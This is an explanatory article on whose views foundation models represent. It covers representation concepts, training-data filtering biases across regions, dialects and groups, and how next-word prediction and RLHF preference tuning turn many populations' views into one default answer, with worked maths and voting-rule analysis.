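# Whose perspectives a foundation model represents: one shared model or separate models for separate communities

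## What does it mean for a model to represent a perspective?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and many people adapt to different uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for systems such as GPT-3, which generates text, and CLIP, which links text to images. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the base for other systems. The debate about perspectives mostly concerns language models, which learn from the writing of many people who come from different places and periods and disagree with one another. When a model answers all its users in the same manner, this disagreement raises the questions of whose views its answers express and whether different communities would do better with their own models.

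### From text to a default answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a missing word or the next word in a vast body of text. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and the training set can therefore be very large. This produces a base model, which continues any passage it receives in the manner of similar passages in its training text.

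Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more deliberate set of examples or judgments. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) lists several methods: developers show the model demonstrations of good answers, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or have the model criticise and revise its own drafts against written principles. Users can also shape an answer without any training, through the prompt, the text they type in.

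When the prompt names no group, place or period, the model gives its default answer. Steering means getting it to answer from a named position instead. The easiest way to do that is with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as, say, a retired farmer in Punjab. Neuman wants researchers to compare the base and post-trained versions of a model to help locate the source of a view. A moral leaning that is already strong in the base model probably comes from the pretraining text, while one that sharpens only after preference tuning may come from that tuning. Even the base model doesn't purely reflect the culture, since somebody selected its text. Bommasani and colleagues warn that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its foundation, so any slant in the base model will carry over.

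### Resemblance, imitation and authorisation

People who ask whether a model "represents" a group can mean at least three things. They may mean resemblance: the model's default answers come out close to the answers that members of the group give. They may mean imitation, where the model can answer as a member of the group would once a prompt asks for it. Or they may mean authorisation, where the group has given the model, or whoever runs it, the right to speak on its behalf. (Theories of political representation differ on what it takes to confer that right.)

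A Colombian election shows how different these are. On 8 March 2026, Gaitana IA, software developed by young members of a Senú community in Coveñas, stood as a candidate for Indigenous seats in the Senate and the House of Representatives. Its co-founder told Latin America Reports, in *'Gaitana IA'* (2026), that it was a consensus tool that organises what users submit, and "not a generative AI". According to *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia's Parliamentary Race*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the plan was for the software to turn a long bill into a few simple pictures. Community members would then vote yes or no, and the majority would decide Gaitana's vote in parliament. Colombian law does not let a non-human register, so two people stood as the formal candidates. They won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat.

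If they had won, Gaitana would have come close to authorisation without resemblance or imitation. According to its co-founder, the software has no opinions of its own about fishing or women's health to compare with Senú opinions, and it isn't meant to play characters on request. An ordinary commercial chatbot could resemble most people in Coveñas by accident, if its default answers on fishing rights happened to match theirs, even though nobody there chose it and it might be unable to answer as someone else when asked. A different chatbot might default to the views of a lawyer in Bogotá and still convincingly imitate a Senú fisherman when asked, without resembling him or being authorised to speak for him.

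A persona prompt can easily make a model use a group's vocabulary without reproducing its attitudes or the trade-offs it makes. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared model answers with published response distributions from the Pew Research Center's American panel. Swapping the entire demographic identity in an ordinary prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the target group's actual views. Yet Neuman cites earlier work in which prompts naming a liberal or conservative identity did change the moral reasons that models gave. Both results can hold because they concern different levels of imitation. Neuman separates lexical mimicry (the right words and stories), attitudinal mimicry (the group's average survey answers) and structural reconstruction, which would reproduce the group's trade-offs, internal disagreements and reactions to conflicting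 interests.

A model that imitated a community perfectly would still not be authorised to speak for it. "People possess not only opinions but political standing", Neuman writes, and a government that owes a community a consultation cannot meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say, just as it cannot replace a vote with an accurate forecast.

### Underwood's models of culture

Ted Underwood's October 2021 essay *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* already contains much of the later dispute over one model or many. Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English at the University of Illinois, wrote it for a Princeton roundtable on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that large language models pose social risks and have no access to meaning, which they tied to what one individual intends to communicate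 to another. Underwood agreed about the risks but rejected this account of meaning, because historians routinely find meaning in things that never had a single author with a clear purpose, such as genres, nursery rhymes and ruins.

On this view, a language model is a model of culture, a record of collective habits that people can study and recombine. Underwood gives the example of artists who added the phrase "Unreal Engine" to their requests and found that CLIP favoured pictures in a consistent, cartoonish style. Many video-game screenshots on the internet have the name of that game software in their captions, so the phrase has picked up a meaning from caption writers that no dictionary gives it.

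If a model captures the habits of some population, then bias in its data is a defect for some purposes and useful for others. A company that offers a model to the public, in web search for example, needs a single picture of the world acceptable to a wide range of audiences, and has to produce it without amplifying harmful biases or filtering out minority discourse. Underwood calls this "a delicate balancing act". Historians are under no such pressure. Their sources were parties to the conflicts they describe, and the work consists of comparing them, so a historian can train separate models on different publications or different slices of the timeline and measure how they diverge. For that purpose a biased corpus is a reason to collect more corpora with other biases. (Most experiments with large models trained only on old texts came later.)

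Cost was an obstacle to training many models. Underwood wrote that this becomes hard when each job takes "thousands of GPUs" (specialised chips), and doubted that universities could pay for what technology companies could. One remedy was to use lighter models. Another was a middle course, a single model that can tell perspectives apart. Researchers were already doing this roughly by fine-tuning the language model BERT on different samples of text, but Underwood preferred to build the distinction in from the start. One group had attached a date to each training text, so that the model responded differently to questions about different years. The same could in principle be done with the venue of publication or the author's nationality, so that every statement came with a social vantage point. The journal version of *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, revised in 2022, added the possibility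 of keeping the language model separate from a database of world knowledge. Editing the database to fit a period or a set of sources might then be relatively cheap.

The middle course depends on labels. A printed newspaper carries its date and title, but a scraped web page often has no reliable information about who wrote it, let alone the writer's nationality, and "community" is a vaguer label than either. So the method suits historical archives better than the open web, where most pretraining text comes from.

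Underwood also warned that deepfakes could create "new hermetically sealed subcultures" and beliefs that are impossible to contest, which the journal version softened to "difficult". The warning is about machines that rewire collective behaviour in general, with fabricated media as the example. It is not an objection to separate models for separate groups, and the same essay recommends training a greater variety of models. It is fair to ask whether a community that consulted only its own model would seal itself off, but Underwood did not address this.

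### Three aims for a model that faces disagreement

A search engine and a historian require different things from a model, and the word "pluralism" is too loose to cover both. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) divides it into three formally defined aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

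Under Overton pluralism, a model should present every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues borrow the name from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. For a question x, they define W(x) as the set of reasonable answers, meaning those that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a significant part of the population agrees with. The model satisfies the definition if its output covers W(x). Here it would present all three positions on the streets. The result depends on who decides which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance, where the model presents a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.

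Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects a requested attribute, which may be a value, a school of thought or a population. For example, a model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should reason from that priority and follow it through. Faithfulness is difficult to establish because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can react strongly to a group label and still be drawing on a stereotype, so a change in the output is not evidence of success. Someone must also decide which attributes the model may adopt.

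Distributional pluralism asks the model to match a population's spread of views. For a question x, a possible answer y and a population G, the requirement is

P(model answers y to x) ≈ P(a member of G answers y to x).

Over many runs, the model would favour broad expansion about half the time. A researcher piloting a survey on simulated respondents needs this behaviour, but it would be odd in an adviser. The model would also pass on harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless developers first excluded some answers as unreasonable. Developers must also specify which population the model represents, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open which one that should be for a general product such as ChatGPT.

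Naming the population too broadly can hide a complete failure. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes, in the other 20%. A model that reverses the groups, giving 20% to the first and 80% to the second, still gets the total exactly right:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Its error on the whole population is zero and its error on each group is 60 percentage points. Anyone who claims that a model represents "the public" therefore has to specify which public, and at what level of detail the model was checked against it. Research has covered the combinations of aim and population unevenly. Of the 38 cases that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by both, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism. None of those 4 tested coverage within a particular country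 or subgroup.

Distributional pluralism is a strict form of resemblance, since the model must match the full spread of a group's answers and not just the average. Steerable pluralism is imitation held to a standard of accuracy. Overton pluralism aims for coverage, which is a different goal from resemblance or imitation. A model could meet all three definitions without anyone having authorised it to represent them.

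Developers can pursue these aims under three arrangements:

- An aggregate model with a single default, trained on the pooled text of many populations and offered to all of them. This is Underwood's web-search case.
- An aggregate model that takes up different positions on request, through persona prompts or through labels of the kind Underwood proposed.
- Separately trained or adapted models: community models, built on the text or judgments of one community, and period models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

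The aims do not correspond neatly to the arrangements, because an aggregate model can present several views in its default answer and a community model can obscure disagreements within its community.

### The World Values Survey and its map

Researchers need human answers for comparison before they can say that a model's answers resemble one country's more than another's. They often use the World Values Survey (WVS), an international research programme that has run in waves since 1981 and has reached over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. An eighth wave began in January 2024. Local organisations interview people face to face, using a common core questionnaire in the local language, and aim for random samples where they can, according to the WVS brochure *Values Change the World*. The WVS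 shares a set of questions with the European Values Study, whose *new dataset versions* notice lists more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions in the two surveys' joint data for 2017 to 2022.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these data into a map on which each country is a point. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies near the traditional end emphasise religion, parental ties and deference to authority, show strong national pride, and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions. According to the brochure, the two axes explain more than 70% of the variation between countries on key variables.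 That figure doesn't cover disagreement within each country, which a single point cannot show. A model placed near Sweden on the map gives average answers similar to Sweden's, but the spread of its answers may be very different from the spread among Swedes.

Ten survey measures fix a country's position, and *Inglehart’s values* gives their wording:

| Axis | What the survey asks |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | How important God is in the respondent's life; whether abortion is justifiable; pride in one's nationality; whether more respect for authority would be good; which qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience or independence |
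| Survival to self-expression | How happy the respondent is; whether they have signed a petition or would; whether homosexuality is justifiable; whether most people can be trusted; which national goals come first out of order, more say for the people, stable prices and free speech |

Several of these items ask about the respondent's own life, such as how proud they are of their nationality and whether they have signed a petition. These questions don't apply to a language model, so a researcher who wants to place one on the map has to have it answer as an imagined person, and the choice of person can change where the model is placed.

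The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement describes the drift of richer and better-educated populations towards the map's secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression". This implies that a model in the same corner is morally ahead of most of humanity, but the survey answers can establish only that the model is some distance from most people on the map.

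## Whose writing goes into the training data, and whose is removed?

Most of a base model's training text comes from the web, but before training starts, developers discard much of what a web crawler collects. A piece of writing may be left out because its author never published it openly, the crawler missed it, or a filter rejected it for its language, quality or offensiveness. Suppose a furniture maker in Cebu, in the Philippines, runs a website in English with a few paragraphs in Cebuano. Researchers have measured what happens to pages much like this one.

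### From the author to the crawl

Most training corpora (collections of text) start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of public web pages. It holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). That is probably more than 100 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), while a typical training set has 200 billion to 20 trillion. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. If the furniture maker mostly talks to customers in a private group, a developer who relies on Common Crawl won't have those conversations.

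The archive isn't a random sample of the open web either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the crawler works outwards from a list of addresses that volunteers first put together in 2008, and that it favours wikis, news sites and blogs. An active minority of users writes most web content, and people in rich, educated, Western democracies write more than their share. English makes up nearly half of a typical month's crawl. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, video and speech datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%.

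State media and AI produce some of the text that models are trained on. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a widely used family of corpora taken from Common Crawl, so a large collection of text in a national language may contain a lot of government messaging. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. New models are therefore learning partly from the output of older ones.

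### Language filters and English from Asia

To build an English corpus, a developer runs each page through a language classifier, which estimates how likely the page is to be in English, and drops the pages that score below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that this removes a larger share of pages from some regions than from others.

Scraped pages rarely identify their authors, so the researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl snapshots of 2020 to 2023. They extracted the owner's topic, occupation and location from the "about" page, then ran ten filters from earlier language models, four for language and six for quality, on another page of the same site. For most of the filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth.

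Under the first policy, a language filter called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains part of the gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a group about product quality and equipment, which scored badly everywhere. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language filters. They saw two reasons, and both apply to the website from Cebu. The classifiers misclassified English passages full of the names of people, products and places, and many pages did contain a second language, which lowers the score of the whole document.

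These figures probably understate the loss, because the study began with pages that one language classifier had already rated as more likely English than not.

### Why a filter trained on Wikipedia rewards some social positions

Next comes the quality filter. The best-studied design is the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt from its published description. They took 240 million words of reference text in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They set these against 240 million words of random Common Crawl pages and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase. If x lists how often each one occurs on a page, w lists the weights and b is a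 constant, then

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Phrases more typical of the reference text raise a page's score, and phrases more typical of ordinary web pages lower it. The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference text, not whether it is accurate or well written, so it matters a great deal who wrote that text.

Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and come disproportionately from cities. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC, *The Guardian* and American newspapers are among the largest sources. The reference text can also be much smaller than the text it helps to select. English Wikipedia has about 4.3 billion tokens, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), while RefinedWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, has 600 billion.

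The classifier has no information about writers' income or education, but it indirectly selects for their circumstances because these affect what they write about and how they phrase it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they matched to census data by postcode and county. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average.

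Each effect was modest. The average score was about one point higher where the share of local adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, or where house prices were twice as high. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

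The occupations in AboutMe show the same pattern. When only top-scoring pages survived, filters of this kind kept a relatively large share of the pages by news correspondents, historians and game developers. Home inspectors and estate agents were among those whose pages the milder policy removed most often. Pages linked to more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. The filters also kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, which favours the furniture maker, although writing about furniture is a disadvantage. Quality filters select topics and styles rather than wealth directly, and some social groups write in those styles more than others do.

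For FineWeb-Edu, which used a newer kind of filter, a language model first graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller model then learned to reproduce those grades and graded the rest. Pages usually needed at least a 3 to be kept. Developers of recent models rely heavily on such filters. For example, the English web text listed in *Apertus* (2025), the technical report of an open model, consists of subsets of Common Crawl selected by classifiers.

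Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that filters that judge pages by educational value still depend a good deal on Wikipedia's style, although judging pages this way ought to reduce that dependence. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Depending on which of three filters they used, 5% to 7% of the pages that had scored 2 or less then passed. Human raters also graded pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did, but they rated only 100 pages, which the researchers had picked because rewriting changed their scores so much.

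The English standard is also spreading to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English filters. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. It reproduced the English filters' criteria even in languages outside its training data. This makes it easier to filter text in languages for which nobody has collected examples of good writing, but speakers of those languages had no part in deciding what counts as good.

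### African American Language in open corpora

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, spoken by many but not all African Americans. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much of it appears in 12 open, mainly English corpora, using a classifier other researchers had developed on tweets. In RedPajama, a corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's LLaMA, they found it in 63,189 of 968 million documents, or 0.007%. The highest share, 0.18%, was in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. FineWeb-Edu, included as a baseline because it deliberately favours educational pages, had 0.0009%. This ordering is consistent with strict filtering removing the dialect, though the corpora also differ in other ways.

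Even these small numbers may be too generous. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked about a thousand of the documents that the classifier had picked out of C4, another popular corpus. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents where the classifier was least confident, and in 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. (The classifier may also have missed genuine examples, so the true share is uncertain in both directions.)

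The documents that did contain the dialect often represented its speakers badly. The annotators thought 51% of those in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated Black speech. About 12% of the documents in that version that the classifier labelled as African American Language shared wording with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a chatbot.

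Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep the mainstream documents. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text. So a Wikipedia-based filter doesn't disadvantage every low-status variety of English, and a filter with a different reference text may do worse.

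Eleven of the 16 filters were also more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than lyrics or tweets in the dialect. Hardly any such transcripts are online, so a developer who fixed the filters would still have too little everyday speech to train on. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

### Toxicity filters and mentions of groups

Developers also filter out toxic text, meaning text that is hateful, abusive or sexually explicit. Some reject any text that contains a word on a list, whatever the context. Others train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as toxic.

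Toxicity filters usually remove much less text than quality filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified the people named in samples of Common Crawl, looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. None of the five toxicity filters removed more than 4.2% of any group's mentions, while the two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. The toxicity filter that removed the most, a list of mostly sexual words known as the Shutterstock list, took out 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of men than of women. One trained on OpenWebText removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

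A quality filter cannot replace a toxicity filter. The quality filter trained on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

Another audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), tested four toxicity filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl. Guardrails are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. They don't alter the training data, but running them on the same sentences shows whether a group that loses text before training also faces more suppression afterwards. The table shows, for each group, the share of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

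| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase word list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT classifier (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

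The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters showed no such gap, and Hatebase, whose slurs mostly target other groups, flagged cisgender mentions more often. The most extreme result came from Llama Guard, which flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions, compared with 26.2% for all other regions combined.

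These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show that 77% of all sentences mentioning transgender people disappear from a corpus. The Central American figure may well reflect guardrails flagging pornography or advertisements for sex, rather than hostility to the region. The Shutterstock filter flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, so nearly every Central American sentence in this set contained one, probably a sexual term. The raw rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the sentences were pornographic, removing them might even improve the picture of Central Americans that a model learns.

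Human judgment provides better evidence that the filters make mistakes. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that the Dolma classifier flagged described how a doctor examines a wart. The systems also flagged passages about Black women or queer characters that the students thought worth keeping.

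Two students can't represent the communities concerned, however, and they disagreed on 15% of the sentences. Stranisci and colleagues also picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are more likely to be borderline, so the 88.5% may be too high for flagged text in general. The audit also covers which groups a sentence mentions, not who wrote it, so it can't establish how much writing by transgender people the filters remove.

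### The case for filtering

These problems don't make an unfiltered corpus a good idea. A raw crawl is full of duplicated privacy notices, computer code, spam, pornography and hate speech. It is also no closer to a fair sample of humanity. Three quarters of the sites in AboutMe belonged to organisations, many of them businesses, and the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for most of the sites whose location Lucy and colleagues could identify.

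Filtering also saves money. Sabolčec and colleagues cite work on English corpora in which a model trained on well-filtered text matched one trained on up to ten times as many tokens. A saving of that size may decide whether a university or a small country can train its own model. The multilingual filter that Sabolčec and colleagues built kept only the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language, and the resulting models did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

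That last result is only partly reassuring, because the tests measure what a model knows about places and customs, which it could learn entirely from people outside the community. The choice of test can also hide the damage done by filtering. *FineVision* (2025) describes an experiment by Pouget and colleagues on models that learn from captioned images. Restricting the data to English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but made the models worse at understanding other cultures and at serving poorer groups. A developer who ran only the Western tests would have thought the filter improved the models. Similarly, the standard tests of language models contain little African American Language, so a developer can remove nearly all of it from the training data without seeing scores fall.

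Stricter filtering helps only up to a point, even on ordinary tests. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made the resulting model worse at its tasks.

In practice, developers have to decide which text to reject and by whose standard. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is general-purpose, and they ask developers to document their criteria and deliberately collect text from people the usual sources miss. Developers of commercial models mostly keep these details private.

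### What more text from a group can fix

More text should help most with gaps in knowledge. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* reports that models make more errors about the economies of poorer countries and recall events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil. It suggests that scarce training data is the likely cause. Training on more text in a dialect should also help a model understand the people who speak it.

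But the new documents have to pass the same filters. Adding a million pages of everyday Cebuano English achieves little if the language classifier rejects most of them. The documents' source matters too, because adding state news, song lyrics or outsiders' descriptions of a group doesn't necessarily provide more of the group's own judgments.

Much everyday conversation is missing from corpora because it is private. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without a community's consent could expose people's personal information or spread a caricature of how they speak. Speakers of a dialect also don't always want a model to use it. In a 2025 study that Deas and colleagues cite, African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. They may still want a chatbot to understand them when they write in their own dialect, which requires good examples of that dialect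 in the training data.

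## How does training merge many populations' views into one default answer?

Pretraining weights each source by its share of the text developers have chosen. Post-training then narrows the range of answers, often towards whatever most raters preferred. Source shares and rater preferences don't fully explain the default answer, though, because some models lose most of their variety before preference tuning begins.

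### Next-word prediction as a weighted average

Suppose group A wrote 90% of a corpus and group B wrote 10%. Group A answers yes to a certain yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and group B does so 20% of the time. During training, the model receives a passage that ends with the question and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the word that actually came next a probability of q, its loss is −ln q, which is small when q is close to 1 and very large when q is close to 0. The training program then adjusts the model to lower its average loss over a huge number of such predictions.

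If nothing in the passage reveals who wrote it, the model has to use one probability for both groups. Across the corpus, the answer is yes in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

of cases. A model that gives yes a probability of q has an average loss of

−[0.65 ln q + 0.35 ln(1 − q)],

and this is lowest when q is exactly 0.65. The loss there is about 0.647. It would be 0.653 if the model used group A's 70%, and 1.62 if it gave yes a probability of 99%, because the model would pay heavily each time the next word was no. The lowest loss therefore comes from matching the frequencies in the text, and always backing the majority is a poor strategy. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the general conditions: with enough data, a flexible enough model and effective optimisation, the predictions should converge to the true frequencies. Real models only approximate this.

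A base model that samples its answers from these probabilities will answer yes in about 65 of 100 runs and no in the rest, so the 65% isn't a moderate opinion halfway between the groups.

The weights are also shares of text, not of people, so a larger group counts for no more if it writes no more. Developers change these weights when they filter the text before training. Each group's share of the passages that resemble the prompt matters most. If group B rarely writes about this question, its weight here will be lower than 10%.

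### How a cue shifts the weights

Most prompts contain some hint about the writer, such as a spelling, a place name or a turn of phrase. Suppose a prompt includes an expression that is nine times as likely to appear in B's text as in A's. The model can use it to update the odds that it is continuing a passage by one group or the other. Multiplying each group's share by the relative likelihood of the cue gives

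A: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9  B: 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

The two sources are now equally probable, so the probability of yes is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The more likely answer has switched from yes to no, but the 45% chance of yes is still 25 points too low for A and 25 points too high for B. The cue would have to be 81 times as likely in B's text as in A's to raise the probability of B to 90%, and even then the model would answer yes 25% of the time instead of B's 20%.

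The rarer a group's writing is, the stronger the cue has to be. In the RedPajama corpus, Deas and colleagues' classifier found African American Language in about one document in 15,000. A cue would need to be roughly 15,000 times as likely in those documents as in the rest to give even odds that the text came from one of them. A few sentences in the dialect might be distinctive enough, but the name of a neighbourhood probably wouldn't be, since outsiders write about it too.

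This account of prompts as evidence has some theoretical support. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) studies models trained on documents from a mixture of sources, each with its own hidden theme. To continue a document well, a model has to infer the theme from the text so far. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can infer the theme of a prompt in the same way, and it reports this behavior in networks trained on a small artificial dataset. The paper is about how models pick up a new task from a few examples, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't establish that a commercial model weighs human populations this neatly.

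### How preference tuning turns 60% into 98%

A base model with these habits makes an unreliable assistant, so developers tune it. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the raters' choices:

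P(a rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

If 60% of raters prefer x, the formula fits when x leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. So far, no information about the split has been lost, since we can calculate the 60–40 split from the lead.

Next, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a coefficient β sets how heavy that penalty is. The ideal solution is

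new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

If x and y start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of x become e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The tuned model then gives x about 98% of the time. Even a model that began by giving x only 10% of the time would end up giving it about 86% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for two competing answers and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and with β at 0.1 the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

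Developers often have good reason to want this. In one widely used dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. But the formula treats a disagreement about values exactly like a careless mistake.

The penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied, and Slocum and colleagues proposed controlling these two effects separately. If developers set the method's variety term to 1, the model's answers reflect the raters' 60–40 split, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give each answer. In practice, the researchers got the best results from a setting between this and standard tuning, because quality began to fall as variety rose.

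### Which voting rule does the reward follow?

With only two answers, the reward favours the one the majority prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with three or more, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

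On the earlier question of car-free streets, 51% of raters might rank broad expansion first, expansion with exemptions second and no change third, while the other 49% rank exemptions first, no change second and broad expansion third. Broad expansion would win a majority against each of the other two answers, with average support of 51%. Expansion with exemptions would get 49% against broad expansion and 100% against no change, an average of 74.5%, so it would receive the highest reward.

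Whether that is good depends on what the model is for. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Critics of the rule object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. This may partly explain why chatbots answer contested questions so cautiously, although the theorem assumes unlimited data and that each answer's score can be set independently.

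Developers can change the voting rule, sometimes without meaning to. Many reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Under this rule, broad expansion would come first with the same raters as before. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

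The result can also depend on which drafts the raters see. Drafts usually come from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of the same point. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of others. A view common in the pretraining text could therefore influence the reward through the number of drafts that express it, as well as through the raters. One remedy is to give less weight to drafts that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide how similar drafts must be to count as close.

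### Hidden differences among raters

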